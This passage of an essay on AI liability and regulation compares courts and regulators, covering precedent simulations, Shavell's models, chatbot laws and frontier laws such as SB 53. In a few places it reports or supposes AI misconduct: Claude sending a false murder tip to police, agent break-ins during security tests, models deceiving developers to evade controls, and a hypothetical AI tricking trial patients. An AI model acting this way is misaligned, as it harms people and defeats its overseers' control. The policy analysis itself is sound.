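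They considered two rules that might be efficient. If the efficient rule has no exceptions, courts should have made fewer exceptions over time. If it has a few sensible exceptions, such as those for fraud or damage to other property, courts should have kept those and gradually abandoned the "idiosyncratic" ones that most states reject. For example, Colorado let homeowners sue builders for purely financial loss in circumstances where Utah did not.

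Courts applied the economic loss rule in 63% of the cases, a generally recognized exception in 25%, and an idiosyncratic exception in 12%. For about the first 20 years, the law seemed to be converging. Exceptions of both kinds became less common, and by the mid-1990s the idiosyncratic ones had fallen to about 10% of cases. Then they increased again. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

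Part of the change came from plaintiffs, who learned to allege fraud or misrepresentation instead of negligence. This helps explain the growth in recognized exceptions, but not the growth in idiosyncratic ones. Courts were mostly adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected, rather than finding new reasons to depart from the rule.

States also moved in different directions. New York courts made exceptions to the economic loss rule in 16% of cases and California courts in 53%, but exceptions were becoming more common in New York and less common in California. Economic growth, the way a state chose its judges and the judges' politics did not explain the differences between states. In 1986 the Supreme Court strongly endorsed the rule in a shipping case. State courts did not have to follow that decision, and they cited it less and less from the early 1990s.

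The evidence for the reversal is thinner than this history may suggest. Only 57 decisions in the study applied an idiosyncratic exception, and the increase after 1995 is only marginally significant. The increase is clearer if we include cases where the court accepted such an exception as valid but found that the facts did not fit it. The sample could also exaggerate the disagreement, because people may stop appealing over a state's rule once it is clear, leaving more cases from places where the law is still unsettled. But the number of appeals was growing, which would be surprising if most people regarded the rule as settled.

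Some of the results support the optimists. States with more cases used fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and in states with more than ten cases, the first ten decisions were more likely to use them than later ones. Courts seem to apply a rule better, or at least more consistently, when they see it often. But experience did not eliminate these exceptions, since about three quarters of the idiosyncratic decisions after 1997 came from states with at least ten cases.

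The study covers only one rule, on a disputed boundary between contract and tort, and Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree faster on less controversial rules. It therefore cannot show how often the common law fails to converge, but it does show that 35 years of litigation in a stable industry may not be enough for courts to settle on a rule.

Comparisons between countries give a more favourable impression of judge-made law. Gennaioli and Shleifer cite research by Rafael La Porta and colleagues, who found more economic freedom in countries that recognize court decisions as a source of law. Other researchers found that these countries also had more developed financial markets. But these countries differ from others in many other ways, and the studies do not track whether any particular rule improved. The construction study is therefore better evidence about the process that Rubin and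 Priest described.

### How many precedents settle a question

Even if every judge follows precedent perfectly, earlier cases may not determine the result of the next one. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated how quickly precedents accumulate into a clear rule, using securities fraud as their example. If the only relevant factor is how badly a company misled investors, each decision narrows the range of cases in doubt. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst deception that escaped liability scored 0.64 and the mildest that led to liability scored 0.72. Only a new case between those scores is open to argument.

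Precedents give less guidance when there are two factors, such as how badly the company misled investors and how much they relied on what it said. A new defendant is certain to lose only if its case is at least as bad on both factors as one an earlier defendant lost, and certain to win only if its case is at least as good on both as one an earlier defendant won. The table shows the share of new cases that remained open to argument in Schauer and Zeckhauser's simulation.

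| Relevant factors | After 10 precedents | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

When cases vary on ten factors, precedents almost never decide a new case. The chance that one random case is at least as bad as another on all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the earlier case must also have had the outcome needed to settle the new one. Schauer and Zeckhauser think real cases can differ in dozens of ways.

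The simulation probably understates how useful precedent is. Its courts announce only who won, while real appeals courts explain which factors mattered, and a good explanation can resolve many cases that no earlier case resembles. Lawyers can also often predict the result when precedent does not strictly determine it, so many of those cases would settle.

Schauer and Zeckhauser reply that opinions seldom reveal how close a decision was. They quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who told Cardozo that "you only have to be 51 percent right." They add that lawyers will argue about how much weight each factor deserves, and that new factors keep appearing as the world changes.

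The simulated precedents also come from every part of the range, and precedents settle less when they are skewed toward one part. In the dog example, if courts hear only about bites in the less crowded half of places, they will eventually know exactly where the line is for those places. They will also know that the owner of a fierce dog is liable in a crowded place, because such an owner would be liable even in a quieter one. But no number of these precedents can settle whether the owner is liable when a calmer dog bites someone in a crowded place, and even one precedent from a crowded place would help more than a thousand more from quiet ones. Under the earlier assumptions, these unsettled cases are half of all situations in crowded places.

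### When the technology changes first

Courts had 35 years to work out the economic loss rule in cases about similar buildings, but AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any of the coordinated suits over it reached trial.

In the example of 100 areas of law, new technology might reverse which rule is better in a fifth of the areas each year, after the courts have ruled. With the original rates of challenge, the share of good rules would then settle at about 55% instead of 80%, which is little better than chance. Gennaioli and Shleifer likewise note that, in their model, the law is sure to converge only if the activities it governs stop changing.

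Most new models will not reverse the best rule. If it was negligent to ignore clear signs that a user of GPT-4o was suicidal, it is probably negligent to ignore them in its successors. More often, new abilities may add new factors. A case about a chatbot that only talks might depend on the user's age, the length of the conversations and the warnings the user received. If the chatbot can also remember earlier conversations and spend the user's money, courts will have to decide how much these abilities matter without an answer from the old precedents. In the simulation, going from two relevant factors to three raises the share of open cases after 100 precedents from about 21% to 49%. The chatbot suits have so far produced far fewer than 100 appellate precedents.

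The pace of technology hardly matters for failures that produce no lawsuits, because the courts are not correcting anything. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the police gave nobody a good reason to sue, so it is unlikely to lead to a precedent about which forms an AI agent may submit.

Legal barriers are less permanent. The economic loss rule also keeps many AI cases out of court, but in the construction study, courts made an exception to it in 171 of 461 cases. People who appeared to have no claim sued anyway, and some persuaded a court to let their claims continue. Victims of AI systems could do the same. But a family with a leaking house knows about the leak and may face a large repair bill, whereas someone who loses $300 because of an AI agent's mistake has little reason to spend years challenging a legal rule.

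Much of negligence law does not refer to any particular technology, which is a good reply to the worry about changing technology. Judges have applied the duty of reasonable care to barges, cars and medicines, and they can apply it to language models without waiting for a precedent about each new version. Gennaioli and Shleifer's model supports this, because distinguishing a case lets a court keep an old rule and adjust it when a new fact becomes important. The argument about product design has already carried over from the social media suits to the chatbot suits.

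I think this reply is right about the general standard, but a developer also needs to know what the standard requires in practice. Whether reasonable care means interrupting a conversation after one mention of suicide or five depends on facts about users and models, and courts learn those facts mostly from the cases they hear. After several years of chatbot suits, judges may have a good idea of how often such conversations go wrong. A judge who then hears the first case about an AI purchasing agent can apply the same standard, but will have to estimate the probability of harm with almost no experience of how these agents fail.

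## Do regulators who act in advance choose failures better?

A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. Lawyers call duties that apply before any harm ex ante regulation, while ex post liability makes someone pay afterwards. A regulator can ask for the test results of a product that has harmed nobody, and it could write rules for AI purchasing agents before any shop loses money to one. It could therefore work from a much better sample of failures than a court. In practice, regulators and legislators often react to whichever cases become famous, and many of the famous AI cases are already in court.

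### Shavell's four tests

The usual starting point is the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; final version 1984), which names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The first is whether a company understands its own risks better than the government does. If it does, liability has an advantage, because it lets the company choose its precautions. The second is whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do. A company worth $10 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion accident than from a $10 million one. The other two are how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit and how much each system costs to run.

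Shavell thought governments had mostly chosen sensibly between liability and regulation. They leave typical accidents mainly to liability and regulate many hazards to health and the environment, where victims often cannot trace the harm to its source.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses most of this mathematically. A company spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and the accident does harm h. Society wants the lowest total of

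x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only liability has a chance q of being sued, and cannot pay more than its assets y. It therefore chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

A company spends too little on safety if it might not be sued for the harm it causes, or if that harm would exceed its assets. A regulator can order it to spend more, but does not know how much harm each company could cause, so it sets one standard based on the average. Low-risk companies then spend too much and high-risk companies too little.

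Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies each have an accident with probability 1/(1 + x), where x and all amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. An accident would do $100 million of harm at one company and $4.9 billion at the other, and each could pay for the harm it caused.

| Arrangement | Low-risk company spends | High-risk company spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
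|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 69 | 158 |
| Liability, 36% chance of suit | 5 | 41 | 179 |
| Liability, 1% chance of suit | 0 | 6 | 806 |
| One rule for both | 49 | 49 | 198 |
| A rule of 9, plus liability with a 36% chance of suit | 9 | 41 | 177 |

Liability and regulation do equally well here when the chance of a suit is 25%. Above that, liability is better, and a modest rule combined with liability is better still. At 1%, liability adds nothing to the rule. Shavell proved that, in general, using both is best unless the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no company would do more than the rule requires, or so strong that no rule is needed.

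Shavell's model gives every accident the same probability, q, of leading to a lawsuit. Only about 2% or 3% of the negligent injuries in the Utah and Colorado hospitals led to a claim, and the share for AI probably varies a great deal between kinds of harm. The best policy could therefore rely mainly on liability for one kind of AI failure and mainly on regulation for another.

### The tests applied to frontier models

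A handful of companies develop frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These companies know far more than any government about how their models behave, which favours liability. But a government may know things that no developer does, such as how close a terrorist group is to making a biological weapon. An extension of Shavell's model covers this situation, where each company knows its own circumstances but only the regulator knows about a danger they all share. If companies underestimate that danger, a rule can correct the mistake.

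Who knows about the harm also matters. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that liability uses what victims know, so it works well when they can tell who harmed them. The family of someone who died after months of recorded conversations with an AI model can often tell who caused the harm, but someone whose bank login a criminal stole with an AI model's help usually can't.

The largest developers could pay for almost any single injury, though the bankruptcy of Character.AI shows that smaller ones may not be able to. A catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developers have. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, choosing between three safety programmes that would each reduce the 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster. The second-to-last column adds the cost of each programme to the expected harm, and the last column adds it to what the developer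 could expect to pay if it were liable for every disaster. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law improves the developer's incentives, because a careful developer may owe nothing even after a disaster. How far it does so depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced programme, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive one, a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A regulator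 could require the comprehensive programme as a condition of releasing the model.

A developer may also be able to affect its chance of being sued. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so that anyone can run it. If a criminal uses the model for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, they might have been able to prove this from its logs. The causation requirement therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release, although a jury might also consider that release careless.

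Shavell (2012) shows that negligence law has a built-in administrative cost advantage over regulation, because nobody pays for it until harm occurs, while regulators have to check companies whether or not they have hurt anyone. But each case is expensive. According to Shavell's 2008 survey, administrative costs average a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Regulation also costs less when there are few companies to check, as there are at the frontier of AI. Inspecting every small business that puts a chatbot on its website would be much harder.

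The tests therefore mostly favour regulation for a possible catastrophe, but they come closer to favouring liability when a company that can pay injures an identifiable person. None of them covers how the regulator decides which risks to regulate.

### Famous cases and public priorities

Schauer and Zeckhauser, who criticized courts for generalizing from unusual cases, found the same habit among legislators. Many American statutes are named after victims. Megan's Law, for example, requires released sex offenders to register with local authorities. The Brady Law on gun control is named after James Brady, the press secretary whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill President Reagan. Gun control mostly targets professional criminals and domestic violence, which have little in common with an attack on a president. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that legislative hearings increasingly feature victims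 instead of experts. A legislator may know that a famous case is unusual and still feel obliged to pass a law that would have prevented it.

A famous case can also be typical. Schauer and Zeckhauser mention the baseball player Lou Gehrig, whose illness was very typical of the disease now named after him. They argue that the problem nearly always arises in litigation, because a court always has a particular dispute in front of it. Legislatures and agencies can avoid the problem, although they increasingly do not. Schauer and Zeckhauser decline to say which kind of institution is better overall.

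In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how one case can come to dominate public debate. People who know little about a risk take their beliefs from others who seem to know more. Some people keep their doubts to themselves because they want approval. Each new expression of concern makes the danger easier to recall and so more believable, which produces further concern. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Activists, companies and officials can start one deliberately. For example, environmental groups publicize disasters, and businesses that want to limit lawsuits publicize enormous punitive awards.

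One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside an old chemical dump. It became national news in 1978, and two years later Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up hazardous waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm was out of proportion to the danger, but they accept that such campaigns can also do good by drawing attention to a long-neglected problem.

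A few years later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checked its own priorities. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), 75 EPA professionals compared 31 environmental problems by the risk of cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and other losses such as poor visibility. *Comparative Risk*, an encyclopedia article, quotes their conclusion that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks." They ranked indoor air pollution and global warming as relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites as a relatively low one, while opinion polls showed the reverse.

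This is good evidence of skew, because the same people compared all 31 problems instead of waiting for complaints about each. But it is not conclusive. Their rankings were partly guesswork, and a problem may be a low risk because the agency already spends money on it. Public opinion was not the only influence. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also blamed detailed instructions in statutes, political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

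Skewed priorities can waste a lot of money. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures. The estimates ranged from net savings to about $99 billion, with a median of $42,000. The median was $78,000 for measures in the field of the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, and $7.6 million for those in the EPA's field, about 100 times as much.

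Life-years saved understate the benefits of the EPA's rules, which also protect wildlife and prevent nonfatal illnesses. Critics later pointed out that many of the most expensive measures never took effect. Even so, a regulator that spread its effort according to expected harm would be unlikely to produce differences this large.

Regulators can improve their sample by making companies report failures. In 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, whether or not anyone sued. They reported 392 crashes in about the first ten months, including 273 from Tesla and 90 from Honda. But Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers. NHTSA therefore warned against using the totals to compare companies. The order revealed many crashes that a search of court records would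 miss, but companies with better ways of detecting crashes reported more of them.

Regulators also learn about failures from lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private litigation helped start car recalls, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had investigated the defect. To the extent that regulators rely on lawsuits, they see the same sample of failures as the courts.

### Chatbot laws that followed deaths

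US state legislatures address some AI failures that courts rarely see. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Some state AI laws cover harms that seldom lead to an injury suit. More than half the states regulate deceptive AI-generated election material, and Illinois has a law on discriminatory AI in hiring. Legislatures also face legal limits on what they can regulate. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws could suppress protected speech such as satire.

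The laws on companion chatbots look more like Schauer and Zeckhauser's examples. Ramakrishnan observes that new statutes on AI liability mostly address the kinds of harm already alleged in lawsuits, such as suicides. New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026, both after Sewell Setzer's death had become national news. His mother, Megan Garcia, spoke in support of the California bill.

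Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. New York also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are children. It also requires measures to keep sexually explicit material away from them.

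The crisis procedures also protect adults, so they fit the ChatGPT suits better than a rule about children would. The reminders are harder to defend, because Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, and it is unclear how much another one would have helped even Setzer. Neither law does much for someone who gets wrong advice about a drug from a chatbot, or whose AI agent loses their money.

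California's law also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This could skew litigation further because, like the Illinois biometric statute, the law makes only one group of claims easier to bring.

On the other hand, the law will produce better data than the lawsuits that inspired it. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The figure will include users who never complained and users who got better, so it will provide a baseline for comparison with the lawsuits. It will not show whether the referrals helped, or how many users in danger the chatbot failed to detect.

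### Frontier laws for disasters that have not happened

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and part of the European Union's AI Act start from possible disasters instead of past victims. Sunstein and Zeckhauser note in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009) that availability, or how easily examples come to mind, can push people toward inaction as well as action. An unprecedented disaster is hard to picture, so a legislature that responded only to famous cases would probably ignore it.

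All three laws use the computing power that went into training as a rough sign of how dangerous a model could be.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (calculations) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Company size for the main duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | None |
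| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The American laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU also requires developers to test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk. A developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

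SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

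Under these definitions, a developer must report to California any catastrophe and any injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorized access to its weights. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception must be reported even if no one is hurt, so California will learn about some near misses that could never produce a plaintiff.

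The regulator will not learn about most of these failures. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the police injured nobody and probably did not involve deceiving Anthropic, so SB 53 would probably not require a developer to report a similar event. The four break-ins during Anthropic's security tests probably fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident too. The suicides in the ChatGPT suits are unlikely to qualify either, because the law does not generally treat a harmful conversation as a loss of control. Outside estimates also suggest that GPT-4o, the model in the first eight of those suits, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, in which case SB 53 would not count it as a frontier model.

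European regulators may hear about more of these cases. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. Under a voluntary code that many large developers have signed, a company should first report a death within ten days of learning that its model may have been involved. The same EU reports could therefore cover both the harms alleged in the chatbot suits and the harms addressed by the frontier laws.

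California also requires large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Both rules give California information that an outside victim would be unlikely to provide. From 2027, the state will publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports.

Congress could override the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposed federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress was still debating whether to override the state laws in autumn 2026. Under the order, the proposal should spare state laws on child safety.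 If Congress followed that advice, the companion-chatbot laws would be much more likely to survive than the frontier laws, and the remaining state laws would address failures more like those in the lawsuits.

### When it pays not to look

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for these laws is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from testing for dangers. If a developer tests for a danger and the model later hurts someone, the tests may help to prove that the model caused the injury. They may also show that the developer knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation. A developer that never ran the tests has fewer damaging documents to hand over.

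Makers of cars, chemicals and many consumer products have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test, keep records or disclose hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers face too little pressure of this kind. The problem is also worse for AI because the developers employ a large share of the world's AI experts and have the best access to the models, so perhaps nobody else can investigate a new danger if they do not.

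Making developers pay for all harm, whether or not they were careless, would not solve this, because they would have even more reason to avoid evidence that their model caused an injury. A large claim can also make a company reckless. If it expects to go bankrupt unless it earns a fortune quickly, it has little to lose from releasing another dangerous model. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to negligence law would help, but not enough, and that developers also need a legal duty to investigate risks, with independent experts or officials to check that they do it properly.

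Companies have a real incentive not to look for failures, but it isn't overwhelming, because testing can also help a defendant. In its reply to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health. The family alleges that the company rushed the model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers, so too little testing can also hurt a defendant. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for unauthorized actions and published what it found, although no victim had made it do so. But a company can stop a voluntary search whenever it becomes too expensive or embarrassing.

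There is little direct evidence on how much AI testing the fear of lawsuits prevents, because companies do not announce the tests they decide not to run. The argument that this fear discourages testing is most persuasive for dangers that nobody outside the company would notice. A jury is also least likely to learn that a company did not test for these dangers.

A duty to report can create a similar problem. If a developer has to report every case of deception it discovers, it can report fewer cases by monitoring less. This is why the duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan calls for matters more than a duty to disclose. The American frontier laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to follow that description, but largely let them decide how hard to look for those risks.

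### Ignorance, lobbying and conjecture

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that making rules in advance requires agreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some experts consider one likely and others consider it fanciful, so legislators may write rules that are far too weak or far too strict. Liability does not require this agreement, because a company that thinks its model is safe can release it and will have to pay damages if the model causes harm. Weil adds that a company has little reason to do more than a rule requires, whereas the threat of damages gives it a reason to look for better precautions.

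This is a good argument when harms reach court. Weil says that liability scales with risk "as revealed in cases where individual plaintiffs suffer real injuries", but many AI failures produce no plaintiff, and a large enough failure would leave no solvent defendant. A company then pays for the risks that show up in court cases and can ignore the others.

Companies can also influence their regulators. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a single agency is an easier target for lobbying than courts spread across many states, though they acknowledge that industries also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits. For example, technology companies lobbied against New York's RAISE Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations, and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.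 The governor then agreed to sign it only if the legislature cut the fines by 90%, dropped the prohibition and brought the text closer to California's. The changes don't prove regulatory capture, since matching rules make compliance easier, but the lower fines and the removal of the prohibition also suited the companies.

The objection that frontier laws regulate conjecture is partly right, because the size of the risk depends almost entirely on assumptions. Even if an accident killed 50 people every year, the annual loss would be $650 million at the $13 million per death used earlier. That is less than the $9 billion a year lost if chatbots contributed to 1% of suicides among ChatGPT's users. The case for the frontier laws therefore depends on disasters much larger than their thresholds.

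A disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion. If the chance of it is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $13 billion a year, which is more than the chatbot figure, but if the chance is 0.001%, the expected loss is $130 million a year. We can't tell from past disasters which probability is closer to the truth.

Such uncertainty is a better reason to collect information than to strictly limit what companies may build. Reports and safety plans cost a large developer little and are useful even if the risk turns out to be small. Ramakrishnan's views have changed with the evidence. In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan argued that detailed AI regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better choice, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought they were emerging.

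### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would look at courts and regulators as they actually work, and use the same reference population for both, such as all AI failures in a year. The next step is to estimate each institution's detection rate for each kind of failure, which is the share of harm it notices and acts on. Multiplying that rate by the expected harm shows where the institution's attention goes. The comparison should also include the harm caused by each institution's mistakes.

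In the earlier example, type A failures cause expected losses of 40 a year and type B failures cause 60. Suppose a regulator detects 50% of type A failures and 30% of type B. The table compares this regulator with the courts and two other invented regulators.

| | Detects of A | Detects of B | Harm detected | A's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 20% | 1% | 8.6 | 93% |
| Regulator | 50% | 30% | 38 | 53% |
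| Regulator with a tenth of the staff | 5% | 3% | 3.8 | 53% |
| Regulator preoccupied with B | 1% | 10% | 6.4 | 6% |

Type A causes 40% of the harm, so even the best of these regulators gives it too much attention, though its skew is much smaller than the courts'. For a given amount of harm from each type, the skew depends only on the ratio between the two detection rates, which is 20 to 1 for the courts and 5 to 3 for the regulator. Cutting the regulator's staff makes it notice less than the courts do, but does not make it any more skewed. Unlike the courts, the regulator in the last row gives type A too little attention. A frontier agency that thought only about catastrophes could end up like this, almost ignoring the people whom chatbots injure now.

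Courts and regulators can also work together. If the regulator in the second row and the courts noticed failures independently, at least one of them would catch 60% of type A and about 31% of type B, or 42 of the 100 failures in total. The gain would be smaller if the regulator learned about most type A failures by reading the same complaints as the judges.

Detection is only useful if the response does more good than harm. Suppose each institution prevents half of the harm it detects. The regulator then prevents 19 a year and the courts 4.3. The regulator is the better choice only if the burden it creates through inspections, compliance and mistaken rules exceeds the burden created by the courts by less than 14.7. Blocking one very useful product could cancel the regulator's advantage. Courts can do similar damage, since a company that fears a mistaken verdict may withdraw a good product.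 Schwartzstein and Shleifer model courts and regulators that both make mistakes about whether a company should have taken a precaution. They find that it can be efficient to let regulation replace lawsuits when an activity is worth more to society than the harm that too little care might cause. Which institution is better depends partly on how competent each one is.

Nobody has measured these detection rates for AI. The malpractice researchers showed how to do it for courts, and a regulator could adapt their method. The regulator could draw a random sample of chatbot conversations and agent tasks from several developers, with safeguards for users' privacy, and have reviewers look for failures. It could then check how many of those failures also appeared in lawsuits and in its own incident reports. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to provide such a sample.

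## Proposals to widen what courts see

Judges and legislatures can change which victims are able to sue, although courts cannot draw a random sample of AI failures. More lawsuits do not necessarily make the sample more representative. The table shows how three hypothetical reforms would change the earlier example, in which type A failures cause losses of 40 a year and type B failures cause losses of 60.

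| Reform | Type A litigated | Type B litigated | Loss that reaches court | Type A's share of docket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 8.6 | 93% |
| Doubles both rates | 40% | 2% | 17.2 | 93% |
| Helps only victims of type A | 40% | 1% | 16.6 | 96% |
| Helps only victims of type B | 20% | 10% | 14 | 57% |

The last reform adds the least litigation but improves the sample most, because Type A causes 40% of the harm. How much a real proposal would improve the sample depends on which additional victims it would bring to court.

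### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) therefore proposes charging companies for the risk earlier, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that came close to such a disaster. Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulators act.

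In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it tricks people into taking part, and the drug harms some of them. If their injuries amount to $1 million, and releasing the system also created a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss, Weil would add punitive damages equal to the expected value of that loss, $10 million. The company would pay $11 million instead of $1 million.

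When there are several victims, each one's share S of the punitive damages is

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm, here $10 million. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total harm for which victims could expect compensation. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the injury would halve that risk, EP is 1, and if it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries. A patient with $100,000 in injuries and an average EP would receive $1 million in punitive damages.

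Weil would also apply strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues that a victim cannot name the precaution a developer should have taken if nobody knows how to make the system safe. In negligence cases, courts also rarely consider whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian can be found negligent for speeding, but not for making an unnecessary trip.

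These changes could bring some of the missing failures to court. A company that spends $50,000 investigating a break-in by an AI agent has little reason to sue for that sum, but it might sue if the break-in suggested a much larger danger. The proposal still requires a legally recognized injury. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably entitled nobody to compensation, so both CP and the punitive damages would be zero.

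N is very hard to estimate. If the chance of disaster in the clinical-trial example were 1 in 100, the punitive damages would be $100 million, and if it were 1 in 100,000, they would be $100,000. Weil suggests that model testers estimate the chance that a system could cause each kind of disaster, and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 10% and 1%, the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The jury would have to use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made before the accident, and Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment suggests that this is hard.

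Weil replies that a regulator has an even harder task, because it must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. This is a good argument against detailed safety rules, but lawmakers don't need to know either thing if they only require companies to test and report.

The punitive award in the example would probably also be unconstitutional, because it is ten times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages at or above that ratio will rarely be lawful, and a statute could not remove the limit.

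### When there is no smaller accident

The $10 million figure applies only if the smaller accident is certain to happen. If the accident has a 1% chance, the punitive damages must be $1 billion for the company's expected payment to be $10 million. If the chance is 0.01%, they must be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. Weil's formula can account for this if CT is the harm expected beforehand. But Weil also describes CT as the harm the system actually did, and under that definition, a company with a 1% chance of an accident would expect to pay only $100,000.

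Weil told AXRP that the proposal does not need many smaller cases, and that companies might behave well because they expected such a case. But companies could also remove the small failures and leave the large risk. Under the formula, total punitive damages stay the same if companies halve the small injuries, but fall to zero if they eliminate them. Weil acknowledges this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and accepts elsewhere that liability deters large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce none of these smaller cases.

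Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability is necessary. Courts have usually refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, and negligence law can already condemn the decision to release a product at all. In a 1951 British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge wrote that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. (The club won, because the risk was small.)

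Strict liability also gives a company poor incentives when the harm exceeds its assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, the $5 billion developer did best by choosing the cheapest safety programme, even though the disaster it risked would do $200 billion of harm. The same objection applies to Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Weil's punitive damages partly avoid the problem, because a court in a smaller case would charge that developer for the expected loss, which is $2 billion with the cheapest programme and $200 million with the safest.

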